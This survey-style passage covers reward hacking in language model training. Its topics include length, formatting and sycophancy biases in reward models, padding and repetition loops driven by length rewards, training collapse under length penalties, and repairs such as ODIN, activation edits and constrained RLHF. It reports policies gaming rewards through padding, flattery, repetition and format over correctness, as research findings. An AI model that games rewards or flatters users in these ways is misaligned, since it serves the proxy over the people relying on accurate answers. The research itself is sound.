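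A penalty can also shorten responses as intended but reduce accuracy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against a strong open reward model from the Skywork family. They subtracted $\lambda$ from the reward for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds. As $\lambda$ rose, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy stayed the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answer.

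The model's average stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and the chance that it was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. The penalty caused the damage, since training without it left accuracy and stated confidence unchanged.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as reward bias substitution, in which suppressing one exploit shifts optimization pressure to another. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and a length penalty discourages hedging further. This resembles the shift from padding to flattery in the earlier example. But the rise in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy, and shorter answers may have been less accurate because they left less room for reasoning. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

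The researchers also measured sycophancy, which did not change significantly. They had some reason to expect a change. In 14,375 responses from eight models to people describing personal conflicts for which other readers had blamed them, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty would give them a slight advantage.

### What the reward models were measuring

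Singhal and colleagues traced the problem to the reward models, which had turned a slight preference for length in the data into a strong one. Always choosing the longer response matched the recorded preference in 56% of WebGPT pairs, and the trained reward model's accuracy was only 61.5%. Across responses to the same prompt, its scores correlated with length at 0.72. During training, the reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer response.

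Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, worked in the opposite direction. They built a reward from simple features and checked whether training on it also raised the score from a strong reward model that took no part in training. One version was

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\text{words in } y}{100} \times \frac{\text{distinct trigrams in } y}{\text{trigrams in } y} \times \text{relevance}(x, y)$$

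where $x$ is the prompt, a trigram is a run of three words, and a text-retrieval model measures relevance.

Rewarding length alone raised the strong model's score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then lowered it. Singhal and colleagues trained for at most 400 steps, which may be why length looked so effective in their experiment. Adding the repetition factor made the later fall much smaller, and adding relevance produced a fairly steady rise, although rewarding relevance alone failed.

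The arithmetic helps explain why the repetition guard wasn't enough. A response has almost as many trigrams as words, so the first two factors multiply to roughly the number of distinct trigrams divided by 100. Writing a 200-word answer twice doubles the length and halves the share of distinct trigrams, which leaves the reward unchanged. Adding 200 words of new but irrelevant text instead doubles the reward. The guard stopped the policy from gaining reward by repeating itself, but the policy could still gain by rambling until Kim and Seo added relevance to the reward.

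For questions with a definite answer, their final version replaces the length factor with similarity to a reference answer. This version gave the most consistent rise in score. A policy can therefore score well with a strong reward model largely by giving long, varied and relevant answers to open questions and staying close to the expected answer on the rest. This suggests that a rising score is weak evidence of subtler improvements, although the reward model may measure other things too.

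Formatting can also influence reward model scores. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took real responses and removed one feature at a time, such as bold text or a list, to make pairs that were otherwise identical. An unbiased reward model should score each version higher about half the time. FsfairX, a widely used open model, scored the version with the feature higher in 95.5% of pairs for bold text and 68.5% for lists, but only 15% for emojis.

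A few examples can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing the formats they were testing from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version won. With lists in 0.14% of the data, about one pair in 700, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5%. With bold text in 0.7%, its preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88%. Developers would be unlikely to notice so few examples by reading a sample of their data.

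Policies then exaggerated the bias, especially when they trained on their own fresh responses. Zhang and colleagues compared offline DPO, which learns from a fixed set of ranked responses, with a version that collects new responses between rounds. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the policy trained with the second version used as much bold text and as many lists as the offline DPO policy did after 60,000, and further rounds increased both.

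### Repairing the reward model

Since the preference for length begins in the data, an obvious fix is to rebalance the data. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. This worked very well on Stack, where the trained policy averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and beat ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, its scores stayed strongly correlated with length, at 0.62 compared with 0.67 before rebalancing. Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble with formatting. Deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists removed 57% of their data and made the reward model less accurate.

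Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, kept all the data and split the score instead. Their reward model has two outputs, or heads, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$). The sum of the two has to predict which response people preferred, while an additional loss pushes the heads apart:

$$|\rho(r_Q, |y|)| - \rho(r_L, |y|)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of responses. Minimizing this loss trains the length head's score to correlate strongly with length and the quality head's score not to. The length head can therefore account for the part of people's choices that length explains. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head.

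ODIN reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. To compare ODIN with ordinary guards, Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and found the best GPT-4 rating each method achieved at each average response length. A stronger KL penalty kept responses short but lowered the rating. Limiting extreme rewards helped at some thresholds and hindered learning at others. A penalty on each token improved the best ratings at a given length, but less than ODIN did.

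ODIN's curve stayed above the others at every length from 210 tokens up, even though the competing methods used more computing power and had more settings to tune. Eight student raters also preferred its responses to those of length-penalized policies with similar average lengths. The direct comparison with penalties used fewer runs, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction.

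Length still mattered after the repair, even though the correlation was near zero. The repaired model matched people's preferences 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer response, but only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one, up from 39.3% before the repair. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, so the repaired model must have chosen it in about 73%, compared with 78% before. Longer responses may often have been better for other reasons, but a correlation pooled over many prompts can miss a preference that remains within each prompt.

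Zhang and colleagues adapted the two-head design to formatting. Bold text was so rare that many training batches contained none, which made the correlation unstable and damaged the reward model. They fixed this by grouping the examples that contained the format and skipping the extra loss elsewhere. The reward model's preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy on other tests.

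### Biases in newer reward models

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove length bias from their training data, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, four of them at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. On school maths problems, they compared how each model scored a wrong solution, a concise correct one and a padded version of the correct one. The fifth, older model favoured padding. Several of the newer ones penalised it so heavily that they more often scored a wrong solution above a padded correct one. Adding a standard length penalty would worsen this bias against padded answers.

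Other biases persisted. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when correct answers began with an expression of doubt. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement higher in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise scored correctly. All five also gave higher scores to answers in particular positions in a list, and their scores varied slightly with how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models.

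Fein and colleagues repaired some of these faults without retraining. They ran padded and concise answers through the reward model, averaged its internal activations for each group, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction $p$ that represents padding. They then removed that direction from the activation $h$ of every new response:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Most reward models compute their score in a final linear step, as $w \cdot h$ for a fixed list of weights $w$. For those models, the repaired score is

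$$w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

This is a weighted sum with a guard term. The guard is the amount of padding the reward model detects, $p \cdot h$, and its weight is how strongly the model's reward depends on padding, $w \cdot p$. If the model penalizes padding, the weight is negative and the repair adds reward instead of subtracting it. The same procedure can therefore correct both the older model and the newer ones without anyone having to guess the weight.

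The repair worked for length, expressions of doubt and, in three models, position. It failed for sycophancy, because removing the direction for agreement also weakened the models' preference for agreeing with users who were right. For stated confidence, full removal raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, because that model's preference for confidence was already informative.

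Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit the final weights $w$ instead of the activations, which is the same operation when the last step is linear. The main difference is how they find the directions. They built a test of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one of similar length, covering faults such as invented authority and missing caveats. For each reward model, they picked three or four of its worst categories and estimated the directions only from training pairs in which the model preferred the flawed answer. Writing $P$ for the projection onto all these directions and $\alpha$ for the strength of the edit, the new weights are

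$$w' = w - \alpha P w$$

Across eight reward models, this raised the rate of correct choices in the targeted categories by an average of 21.1 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with general preference data did 13.7 points worse. Removing a general direction for style and elaboration lowered the rate by 0.8 points on average, while removing the full directions in the same test raised it by 16.7. These faults were mostly not about style, so a style penalty would not have fixed them.

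### Which repairs carry over

A repair is more useful if it also works on prompts its developers never used. Fein and colleagues built their length direction from maths solutions alone, then tested it on a broad set of chat, safety and reasoning responses. The repair reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 in the older model, and average accuracy across the five models fell by less than a point. For a test on open-ended instructions, they built a new direction from similar prompts, so there is weaker evidence that the maths direction would work there.

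A correction for one fault carries over less reliably to a different fault. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of FsfairX that its developers had retrained to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Researchers at Google DeepMind similarly criticize ODIN and length penalties for addressing a single artifact that someone has already noticed, and propose augmenting the training data to cover artifacts in general. Singhal and colleagues had tried a simple version of this, adding pairs in which an otherwise better response should lose because it answers a different prompt. The reward models became less sensitive to length without losing accuracy, but the resulting policies beat ordinary RLHF only on Stack.

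HARVE's results outside the targeted categories are mixed. On the remaining categories of its own test, five reward models improved and three got worse, by up to 1.9 points. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate test, seven of the eight improved, though one of those doubled its score on chat but lost about seven points on maths. Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench when choosing the strength of each edit, so it is not a fully independent check. They did not train a policy on any of the edited models.

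That last step matters because a policy can produce responses unlike any in the test set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias or overcorrects it, even if the true quality of every response is known. They construct four starting policies with the same reward model, repair and test results, but the repair succeeds with one policy and fails in different ways with others. A guard that helped one policy may therefore harm another, even with the same reward model.

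They also retested an earlier method that fits a curve to the relation between reward and length and subtracts it. The average correlation across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but within individual prompts, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter responses, and three of these had a stronger length bias than before. When the researchers sampled several solutions to each maths problem and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. Fein and colleagues' method did better, improving results on open-ended instructions for four of the five models.

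### Judges with the same preferences

Researchers often use language models to judge the results, and these models share many of the biases under study. In the paired test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of cases, the version with emojis in 87% and the version with a list in 76%. Human choices on a public comparison site show a milder preference for bold text and lists, and almost none for emojis. A guard against emojis could therefore please users but lower the score from GPT-4.

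This makes some of the results above hard to interpret. On RLCD, the policy trained with a length penalty lost to ordinary RLHF, but its responses were 22 tokens shorter. The penalty may have made them less useful, or the judges may have favoured longer responses. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing policies at similar lengths, though their human raters were also told to consider brevity. Kim and Seo used a reward model to judge quality, so any bias it shares with their simple reward would look like success.

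Changing the reward model used as a judge can also change how models rank. Zhang and colleagues re-ranked eight systems with a reward model they had corrected for bias toward bold text and lists. All four Llama models dropped one to three places, and all four systems built on Claude or GPT-4 rose one to four.

Tests with known answers don't depend on a judge's preferences, but their results can conflict. In the GRPO experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the penalty looked successful on length and MMLU, but the TriviaQA results would have led a developer to remove it. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any such repair by optimizing at least two different starting models against it, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported results to rule out a shift to another bias. Their recommended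 checks can only detect shifts to behaviours that someone has thought to measure.

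## Experiments on repetition, length and format terms in reasoning training

When a program checks the final answer, the main reward does not depend on how the model writes its reasoning. Most of the pressure on length, repetition and layout comes from terms developers add, so researchers can remove one term and see what changes.

### A length reward that led to a repetition penalty

Yeo and colleagues added the length reward in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* to fix a problem in their earlier training runs. They had first trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already learned to imitate a stronger model's long reasoning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and nothing else. Responses grew longer during training until many exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens without giving an answer. Accuracy fell, and at one point in each run it dropped almost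 to zero.

The new reward, introduced earlier, followed a cosine curve. With $r_0$ for the value of a very short response and $r_L$ for the value of one just below the limit $L_{\max}$, it was

$$R(y) = r_L + \frac{r_0 - r_L}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi |y|}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $r_0$ and $r_L$ were 2 and 1 for correct answers, and −10 and 0 for wrong ones. Length and training accuracy were more stable than with the correctness reward, and scores on separate tests improved.

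The repetition that followed is easy to explain from these numbers. Suppose the model has a fixed chance $p$ of solving a question, however much it writes. Going from a very short response to one just below the limit costs 1 point when the answer is right and gains 10 when it is wrong, so the expected reward changes by

$$10(1 - p) - p = 10 - 11p$$

Padding therefore raises the expected reward on every question that the model solves less than about 91% of the time, by up to 4.5 points at $p = 0.5$ and 8.9 at $p = 0.1$. This agrees with the training results of Yeo and colleagues, where lower accuracy led to more repetition and required a stronger penalty.

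Reasoning length grew explosively when longer correct answers received higher rewards than shorter ones. Responses also grew longer when the reward for a correct answer was lower relative to the penalty for a wrong one, which Yeo and colleagues interpret as learned risk aversion. If a short answer scores 6 when right and −10 when wrong, answering immediately has a positive expected reward only if the answer is more than 62.5% likely to be right. If a right answer scores 10 instead, the threshold is 50%.

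The repetition penalty described earlier subtracts 0.05 for each token in a repeated run of 40 tokens. This is large compared with the length reward it counteracts. With a limit of 14,336 generated tokens, the length reward for a wrong answer rises by at most 0.0011 per extra token. Repeating a 100-token paragraph therefore gains at most 0.11 and loses 5.

The developers also had to decide how far back each penalty should reach. PPO normally gives a token credit or blame for rewards that arrive later in the response. Yeo and colleagues gave each type of reward its own discount factor $\gamma_m$:

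$$A_t = \sum_{m} \sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma_m^{\,l} \, r_{m,\,t+l} - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_{m,\,t+l}$ is the reward of type $m$ that arrives $l$ tokens after token $t$, and $V(s_t)$ is the total reward the algorithm expected at that point. With a discount factor of 1, the penalty for a loop near the end of a response applies in full to all the sound reasoning before it. With 0.99, a token 100 places before the loop receives 37% of the penalty, and one 1,000 places before it receives almost none. The correctness reward arrives only at the end, so it needs a discount factor close to 1 to reach the early steps.

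The table gives accuracy in percent on two maths tests (MATH-500 and AIME 2024), a science and maths test (TheoremQA) and a general one (MMLU-Pro).

| Correctness discount | Repetition discount | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
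| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

Discounting the correctness reward hurt performance substantially. The evidence that discounting the repetition penalty helps is much weaker. A discount factor of 0.999 gave better results than no discount on three of the four tests, but 0.99, which Yeo and colleagues used in most of their other runs, gave worse results on three of the four.

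A low correctness discount also made the model write "alternatively," more often, because it abandoned each approach quickly. Yeo and colleagues had treated a decline in that word as a sign of worsening reasoning, so a developer who tracked only how often it appeared would have thought this run was improving.

The main comparison was between two training runs with the length reward, one with the repetition penalty and one without. The penalty shortened responses and improved test results. This is the clearest published case of one guard creating the need for another. The accuracy check was sound throughout, but the length reward, added to control one failure, rewarded repetition. Giving every wrong answer the same score would have removed that incentive, but also the encouragement to think longer about hard problems.

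The length reward probably reinforced loops that were already there. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined small models that had learned by imitating long reasoning, without reinforcement learning. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, repetition accounted for over 60% of wrong answers on MATH-500. One response contained the word "wait" 577 times. Yeo and colleagues started from models trained in a similar way.

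### The same kind of guard on a model trained to be brief

*HAPO* tested a repetition penalty alongside a length reward that pushes in the opposite direction. For each question, the training system remembers the length $h$ of the shortest correct response so far and computes

$$f(y) = \cos\!\left(\min\!\left(\frac{\pi |y|}{2h},\; \pi\right)\right)$$

This is positive for responses shorter than the record and negative for longer ones. If the record is 500 tokens, a correct answer of 167 tokens gets a bonus of 0.87 in addition to the reward of 1 for correctness. A long correct answer loses at most 0.7. A wrong answer loses up to 1 if it is longer than the record and gets no bonus if it is shorter.

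The developers then subtracted the share of tokens in repeated three-token sequences from the reward, with a weight of 1. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy and average token count on tests ranging from school maths to competition problems.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.7%, 2,066 | 79.2%, 6,449 | 29.4%, 14,615 |
| Length reward | 79.1%, 661 | 81.1%, 2,978 | 26.6%, 8,171 |
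| Length reward and repetition penalty | 73.6%, 404 | 73.1%, 2,782 | 17.7%, 6,996 |

The penalty shortened the answers further and lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The developers suspect that it was too strong and suggest reducing its weight and applying it to longer token sequences. Using longer sequences would probably help, because a longer solution has more chances to repeat three-token phrases that are common in mathematical writing, which makes the penalty act as a second length penalty.

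The developers had designed the reward so that every correct answer would outscore every wrong one, but the penalty also broke this guarantee. With the penalty, a long correct answer with 40% of its tokens in repeated runs scores 1 − 0.7 − 0.4 = −0.1, which is lower than the −0.05 for a short wrong answer with 5% of its tokens in repeated runs.

A lower weight might help less than the developers expect, because they sampled only two responses per question. When GRPO normalizes two different rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the difference. Suppose both responses are wrong and shorter than the record. They would tie without the repetition penalty and have no effect on training, but a penalty of any weight gives the less repetitive one an advantage of +1.

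In the paper, the smallest weight on the length reward lowered accuracy the most, which the same arithmetic can explain. Without the repetition penalty, average accuracy was 66.0% with no length reward, 59.0% at a weight of 0.1, 59.6% at 0.5 and 62.2% at 1. The developers suspect that GRPO's normalization is the cause. Any two responses rank in the same order at every positive weight in this range, so if training normalized each pair separately, the three runs with a length reward had effectively the same reward. The three-point spread between them would then be chance. The repetition penalty lowered the average by 7.5 points, which is well outside that spread but still comes from one run.

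### Why length penalties can make training collapse

Training a model to be brief can also destroy its reasoning. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, discussed earlier, reported that accuracy fell to zero under explicit length penalties. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on how GRPO treats wrong answers.

Suppose a model gives four wrong answers, of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the reward subtracts a small penalty for each token. The advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. As in the earlier four-response example, a much smaller penalty would give the same advantages, and so would lengths of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003. The rewards differ only because of length, so training on this group teaches the model only to write less. A model that reasons less solves fewer hard questions, which produces more groups where every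 answer is wrong.

In groups with both right and wrong answers, correctness accounts for most of the variation. The penalty then favours shorter wrong answers only slightly, but it does so at almost every step.

Advantages in all-wrong groups are a problem because they don't shrink as the differences in length become trivial. Lee and colleagues go further and argue that they grow without limit, but no response in a group of 16 can have a normalized advantage above $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9.

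Rewarding brevity only among correct answers avoids this problem. All-wrong groups then have equal rewards and produce no update, and shortened reasoning earns a bonus only if it reaches the right answer. The same problem can still occur in groups where every answer is correct, because their rewards differ only by length. For a question the model solves 90% of the time, about 19% of groups of 16 are entirely correct. All-wrong groups are rarer on most questions, and make up only about 3% even when the model solves the question 20% of the time.

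To test the explanation, Lee and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps in separate runs with different rewards. In five of the runs, a correct answer earned 1 plus a brevity bonus of up to 0.3, and a length term with weight $\beta$ applied to wrong answers. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500, where the starting model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

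| Weight on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0$, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| $\beta = 0$, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| $\beta = 0.10$ | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

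The table is weak evidence for Lee and colleagues' conclusion that even a tiny length penalty on wrong answers triggers collapse. One of the two runs without the penalty also collapsed, and until step 800 it looked almost identical to the run with $\beta = 0.01$. All five runs had the same brevity bonus, which could be the main cause. If half of such runs collapse even without the penalty, all three runs with it would collapse by chance one time in eight.

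The paper's formula for these runs subtracts $\beta(1 - |y|/L)$ from wrong answers, which penalizes short ones most, but the theory assumes that long ones are penalized most. The lengths at step 400 fit the formula better, since responses were longer when $\beta$ was larger. GRPO-LEAD, another of the collapsed methods, gives every wrong answer a flat −1 in the paper's list of rewards, so a length penalty on wrong answers can't explain its collapse.

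A simpler run supports the general warning. Its reward subtracted up to 0.3 for length from every response, right or wrong. At step 400, the model had 86.8% accuracy and used 41% fewer tokens than the starting model, so the penalty would have looked successful if training had stopped there. By the end of the run, accuracy had fallen to 68.0%, with 561 tokens.

*HAPO* also penalizes long wrong answers, but its models kept most of their accuracy. Its developers selected the best checkpoint, however, which could hide a later collapse. In their study of looping in small models, Zhang and colleagues added a mild length penalty to GRPO and cut response length by about half with little or no loss of accuracy.

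Lee and colleagues' own remedy gives the brevity bonus only to correct answers and adjusts its weight during training. The weight grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds up, and shrinks by 5% at a time when accuracy has dropped by more than two points over 100 steps. It therefore acts rather like a Lagrange multiplier on a constraint that accuracy must not fall. The bonus also measures length against a recent average for correct answers instead of a fixed maximum. The training run ended at 88.4% on MATH-500 with 62% fewer tokens, but accuracy on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Since one of the two runs with a fixed bonus also avoided collapse, a single stable run isn't enough to show that the adjustments prevented it.

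### A penalty that brought back the reasoning text

A length penalty can lengthen reasoning if it applies to something other than the reasoning. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models at Tencent on about 304,000 maths and science questions with checked answers and 36,000 general prompts, such as writing tasks. A reward model scored answers to the general prompts from −5 to 5. Each response had a thinking section followed by an answer. On the general prompts, the answers quickly grew longer while the thinking stayed the same length, because the reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores.

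Zeng and colleagues added two guards for the general prompts. The first applies DAPO's gradual penalty to the length of the answer minus the length of the thinking. The penalty begins when this difference is 512 tokens and reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,048. The second subtracts 0.00025 per token for answers longer than 1,024 tokens, also up to 1. Each guard has a weight of 2, so together they could subtract up to 4 points. With the guards, the 8-billion-parameter model's thinking and answers grew longer together, and its answers were shorter than without them.

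That growth is weaker evidence of better reasoning than it appears, because a model can avoid the first penalty by shortening its answer or padding its thinking, and the comparison measured only length. When Zeng and colleagues trained on the general prompts alone, with the same guards, both sections grew rapidly after about 50 steps, and they stopped the run at around step 150. The first penalty limits the gap between the two sections but not their total length. Mixing in the maths and science questions kept growth gradual, so the checked answers seem to have prevented the rapid growth that the length guards could not.

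### Training on format and length alone

If guards shape behaviour this strongly, they may also account for some of the progress that developers attribute to the main reward. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested this by removing the main reward altogether. Their format term gave 1 if the response contained a boxed final answer that software could read as valid mathematics, whether or not it was right. In some runs they added a length term. With $x$ for length as a share of the maximum and $p$ for the preferred share, normally 0.5, it was

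$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x \le p \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x - p}{1 - p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x > p \end{cases}$$

The length term rises from 0 to 1 at the preferred length and falls to −1 at the maximum. A badly formatted response cannot earn a positive total reward, even at the preferred length.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on three maths tests.

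| Model | Before training | Correctness | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B variant | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

The format term alone produced 91% of the gain from rewarding correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 59% for the Llama variant and 44% for Mathstral. About 85% of the improvement came in the first 15 steps, when the format and correctness runs were nearly indistinguishable. The format run then stopped improving.

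Xin and colleagues argue that training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. They gave each version of the 7-billion-parameter model 64 attempts per question and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. On MATH-500, that share was 94.0% before training and 94.4% after training with either the correctness reward or the format and length reward. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, it rose from 63.3% to 73.3% with the correctness reward and to 66.7% with the format and length reward.

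Results on Qwen models need particular care because other researchers had seen these models improve even with random rewards. One suspected cause was clipping, a limit on how far each update can change the model. Xin and colleagues switched clipping off and still reached 55.0%. They also found gains on newer tests that the model is unlikely to have seen during its original training.

A correctness reward already teaches format, because the checker must find an answer before it can mark it. The 91% figure therefore doesn't mean that a format term adds 91% of the gain in an ordinary recipe. In a separate test on MATH-500, training on correctness alone raised the share of responses in a valid format from 87.3% to 95.0%, and accuracy from 61.7% to 74.0%. Training on format alone raised them to 96.3% and 70.1%. The two rewards overlap, which helps explain why removing a format term often makes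 little difference.

Because of this overlap, guards may conceal a bad main reward. A rise in accuracy during the first few steps is weak evidence that the main reward works if a format check could have produced the same rise. Developers with a faulty answer checker and a good format term might see accuracy rise at first and discover the fault only when the gains from better formatting ran out.

The length term helped most when the preferred length was between 40% and 80% of the maximum, which gave average accuracies from 55.4% to 57.4%. At 10%, responses kept shrinking and accuracy fell after an early rise. In another run, Xin and colleagues combined a correctness reward with a bonus that grew steadily with length. By step 54, 52.9% of responses were hitting the length limit, and accuracy had fallen sharply. As in the experiments by Yeo and colleagues, rewarding length made responses longer,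 even with a correct-answer checker in place.

### Weights, accuracy and chance

These ablations give developers little basis for copying a weight from one recipe to another. The same repetition penalty can have a stronger or weaker effect depending on the length reward used with it, the number of responses in a group and how often the model is right. Accuracy also changes during training. The length reward of Yeo and colleagues strongly encourages padding on a question that the model solves half the time, but encourages brevity on one it solves 95% of the time. They suggest adjusting the penalty during training, though they did not test this.

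Most of the models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and most comparisons use one training run per setting. Repeating runs takes a lot of compute. Each of Lee and colleagues' runs, for example, took about 48 hours of GPU time. They estimate that detecting a difference of one or two points would require about 2,000 test questions, but several of the tests have far fewer. Xin and colleagues' format and length reward beat their correctness reward by 3.8 points on average for the 7-billion-parameter model, but more than half of that lead came from two more correct answers on AIME 2024.

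The collapsed runs lost 20 points or more, which is too much to be due to chance in the choice of test questions. The cause of the loss is harder to establish because two runs with the same reward ended 25 points apart.

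## Sums, constraints and gates compared in language model training

A few studies keep the rewards the same and change only the rule that combines them, and their results conflict. In one experiment on dialogue, constraints beat a carefully tuned weighted sum. In a later experiment on maths, a constraint did as badly as simple addition, and the model ended up guessing under both.

### Stopping each reward where it ceases to help

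In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. Two rewards compared its line with the one in the original transcript. The first, METEOR, is a machine translation metric that scores matches in words, synonyms and phrasing. The second, the intent reward, was 1 if a classifier assigned both lines the same type, such as informing or asking.

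To find how far each reward stays useful, the researchers trained with one reward at a time and no KL penalty, five runs for each, while tracking a separate evaluation score. The score rose at first, then fell as the reward kept climbing. They call the reward's value at the peak its proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best value for one depends on the other. The researchers therefore used the data from all ten runs to fit the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. The fitted function peaked at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, and they used these values as targets.

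The evaluation score, used in place of human ratings, averaged measures of word overlap, variety and length. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these measures because they peaked and then fell as either reward increased. The experiment therefore tests how well each rule works when increasing the rewards is known to eventually stop improving the score. It can't show which conversations people would prefer.

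Most of the constraints discussed so far limit something undesirable, but these limit the rewards themselves. With $\theta_k$ for the proxy point of reward $r_k$, the most successful version was

$$\min_\pi \ D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k] = \theta_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

The policy stays as close as possible to the starting model while meeting each reward target exactly. The multipliers can become negative, so if METEOR exceeds its target, training pushes it back down. Another version requires each reward to be at least its target. A third maximizes the weighted sum while keeping each reward at or below its target.

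The weighted sum used PPO with an adaptive KL penalty. For a fair comparison, the researchers chose its weights from ten trial runs, the number they had needed to find the proxy points. The exact-target and minimum-target versions both scored higher than the weighted sum. In the minimum-target version, intent drifted past its proxy point, and the final score was slightly lower than the exact-target version's. The third version did less well, and its multipliers could oscillate, as expected from the theory of these methods. A fixed-weight penalty on the squared distance from the targets also did worse than the two best versions, which suggests that adjusting the weights during training helped.

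The tuned weights also depended on when training stopped. When training ran three times as long, the exact-target constraint was more stable than the weighted sum. A weighted sum keeps rewarding further increases, so developers who tune its weights are tuning them for a particular length of training.

The constrained method was also sensitive to its reward targets. Lowering them by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off too low. When they were 10% higher, the policy kept increasing the rewards past the point where they helped, and the score fell. Targets from the single-reward runs, which ignored the correlation between rewards, also did worse than targets set jointly.

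Finding targets this accurate requires repeated access to the true objective, which in a real system would usually mean paying people for ratings. To reduce this expense, the researchers used a search that adjusted the targets during a single run of 256,000 steps, while the other methods needed about 1.4 million steps, including their preliminary runs. The search still needed the evaluation score for new pairs of targets, and it sometimes settled on a lower peak. It also handled only two rewards, with a fairly small range of achievable values.

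### Limits on unsafe responses

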